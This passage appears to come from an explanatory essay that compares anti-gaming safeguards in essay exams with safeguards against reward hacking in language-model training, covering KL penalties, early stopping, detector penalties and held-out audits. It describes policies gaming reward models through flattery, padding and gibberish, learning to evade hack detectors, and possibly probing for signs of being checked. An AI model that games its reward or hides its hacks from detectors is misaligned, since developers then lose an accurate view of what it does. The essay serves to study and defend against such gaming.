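Hiding a reward model's features does little to stop a policy from gaming it, because the policy learns from the scores and, like the gibberish attack, doesn't need a list of features. The weights of a secret formula are also easy to recover from enough scores. For example, e-rater V.2 has ten weighted features and a constant, so someone who could measure the features and see unrounded scores could work out the formula from just 11 suitable essays.

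Secrecy may help a little with a reward-seeking policy, because such a policy acts on what it believes about its grader. A developer could keep descriptions of the grader out of the training data, but the model could still infer much of what the grader scores highly from the rewards it gets, as the late version of o3 may have done.

### New questions and limited attempts

New questions defeat memorized answers, but in Pearson's experience, students who could no longer memorize whole essays moved to templates that work for almost any question. Fresh training prompts likewise prevent a policy from memorizing well-rewarded answers, but padding and flattery still work on new prompts, as the gibberish attack did.

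Limiting attempts reduces optimization pressure more directly. Students who can retake a test and report their best result are doing a small version of best-of-n. TOEFL score reports include a "MyBest" score, which combines a student's highest result on each section over the last two years. If a student's writing score varies between sittings with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of three attempts will be about 0.4 points above the student's average, even if their writing doesn't improve. The report also gives the student's latest scores, so a university can compare the two.

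A developer has much finer control and can stop training at any step, but it is hard to know when to stop. In Ye and Benton's runs, the expert's scores began to fall within a few hundred steps, but the point varied considerably between runs, so a fixed schedule would not have worked. Early stopping also gives up whatever improvement a better reward could have produced. With an unrepaired proxy, runs stopped in time achieved only 39 percent of the possible gain on writing research plans, and even less on short stories.

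The KL penalty also limits optimization. It is effective against tricks that the starting model almost never uses, but weak against common ones. Suppose a share $p$ of the starting model's answers contain some trick, and training raises that share to $q$. The KL divergence must then be at least

$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The table shows this minimum for a trick that spreads to 90 percent of answers, along with the penalty when $\beta$ is 0.1.

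| Share of the starting model's answers with the trick | Minimum KL divergence | Penalty in points of reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| One in a million | 12.1 | 1.21 |

Chatbots often write lists, agree with users and add unnecessary sentences, so a policy can do much more of this and incur only a small KL penalty. Gibberish incurs a far larger penalty because the starting model would hardly ever produce it. The penalty is also an average over all answers, so rare misbehavior adds little to it. A habit that grows from one answer in 10,000 to one in 100 requires a KL divergence of only about 0.04.

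Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score a policy reached at a given KL divergence. In their experiments it acted much like early stopping, though they warned that this could depend on the training settings. A developer who uses the penalty therefore still needs another way to decide how far the policy should move.

Exams have no close equivalent of the KL penalty. A testing organization can't deduct points from a student for writing differently than before, and wouldn't want to, since a student's writing also changes when it improves.

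### Penalties for cheating

Since 2022, Pearson has given a zero to essays whose gaming score, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds a set threshold. ETS analysts check GRE essays with software that looks for similar text, and ETS can cancel scores. These penalties work partly because they deter students. A student considering a template has to weigh a possible higher score against a zero, another test fee and perhaps a missed application deadline, and many will decide against it.

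An ordinary policy doesn't make this decision. A penalty is a lower reward, and training makes the penalized kind of answer less common. If a detector decides which answers to penalize, the policy learns to avoid hacks that the detector can catch. It can do so by answering honestly or by hacking in ways the detector misses.

An imaginary policy produces honest answers, which earn a reward of 1, and hacks, which earn 2. The developer subtracts 3 points from every hack that the detector catches. The table shows the best policy under the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1$.

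| Kind of answer | Before training | Trained without the penalty | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 60% | 84% |
| Hack that the detector catches | 15% | 30% | 2% |
| Hack that the detector misses | 5% | 10% | 14% |

The penalty reduces hacking from 40 percent of answers to 16 percent. But undetected hacks become more common than without the penalty, and a developer who relied on the detector would see hacking in only 2 percent of answers. In this example, the policy need not know about the detector or intend to hide anything. A policy that did reason about its grader could also look for signs that someone was checking.

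Leaving detected hacks out of training, instead of penalizing them, puts less pressure on the model to evade detection but still favors the hacks the detector misses. It is safer to use the detector to find and fix flaws in the reward, while keeping its verdicts out of training. Students evade detection too, as Pearson's falling rates show. But the chance of a future detector or a human review may also deter a student, while a penalty during training has no such effect on an ordinary policy.

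### Audits

An audit test measures the same skill as an important exam, but students have no reason to prepare for it. American researchers have used the National Assessment of Educational Progress as an audit test because it tests samples of students and gives no individual scores. If scores on a state's own exam rise much faster than scores on the national one, some of the rise probably comes from coaching rather than better skills.

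In training, a held-out human evaluation can do the same job. People judge a sample of the policy's answers, but the developer doesn't use their judgments as a reward, so the policy can't learn to exploit them directly. It can still exploit a weakness that the evaluators share with the reward model, as appeared to happen in Wen's experiment when programs passed the students' simple tests.

The evaluators therefore need more time or better evidence than the people whose preferences trained the reward model. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues could rely on answers that three to five people had agreed on without a time limit. Getting such agreement for every training answer would be too expensive, but an audit of a few hundred is feasible.

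An audit also has to stay separate from training. Ye and Benton added their spot-check grades to the data they used to update the proxy. This saves money, but those grades can no longer independently test the result. Choosing the best of many trained versions by audit score is also a problem, though a milder one, because it favors versions that were lucky on the audit.

Finally, developers have to act on what an audit finds. Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its other evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

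| Safeguard in testing | Counterpart in training | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human reader | Human spot checks | Transfers in part | People can't read every answer, but a small sample can show that quality is falling if they can recognize bad answers |
| Advisory flags | Detectors of unusual outputs, reward model uncertainty | Transfers in part | False alarms do little harm, but a policy can learn to evade any detector that affects its reward |
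| Secrecy about features | Hiding how the reward model works | Does not transfer | The policy gets a score for every answer and needs no list of features |
| New questions | Fresh training prompts | Transfers in part | They prevent memorized answers but not tricks that work on any prompt |
| Limited attempts | Early stopping, KL penalty | Transfers | Developers control the amount of optimization more precisely than testers do, but need another measure to set the limit |
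| Penalties for cheating | Lower reward for detected hacks | Does not transfer | An ordinary policy isn't deterred in advance, and undetected hacks still earn reward |
| Audit test | Held-out human evaluation | Transfers | It stays informative if developers keep it out of training and give evaluators enough time |
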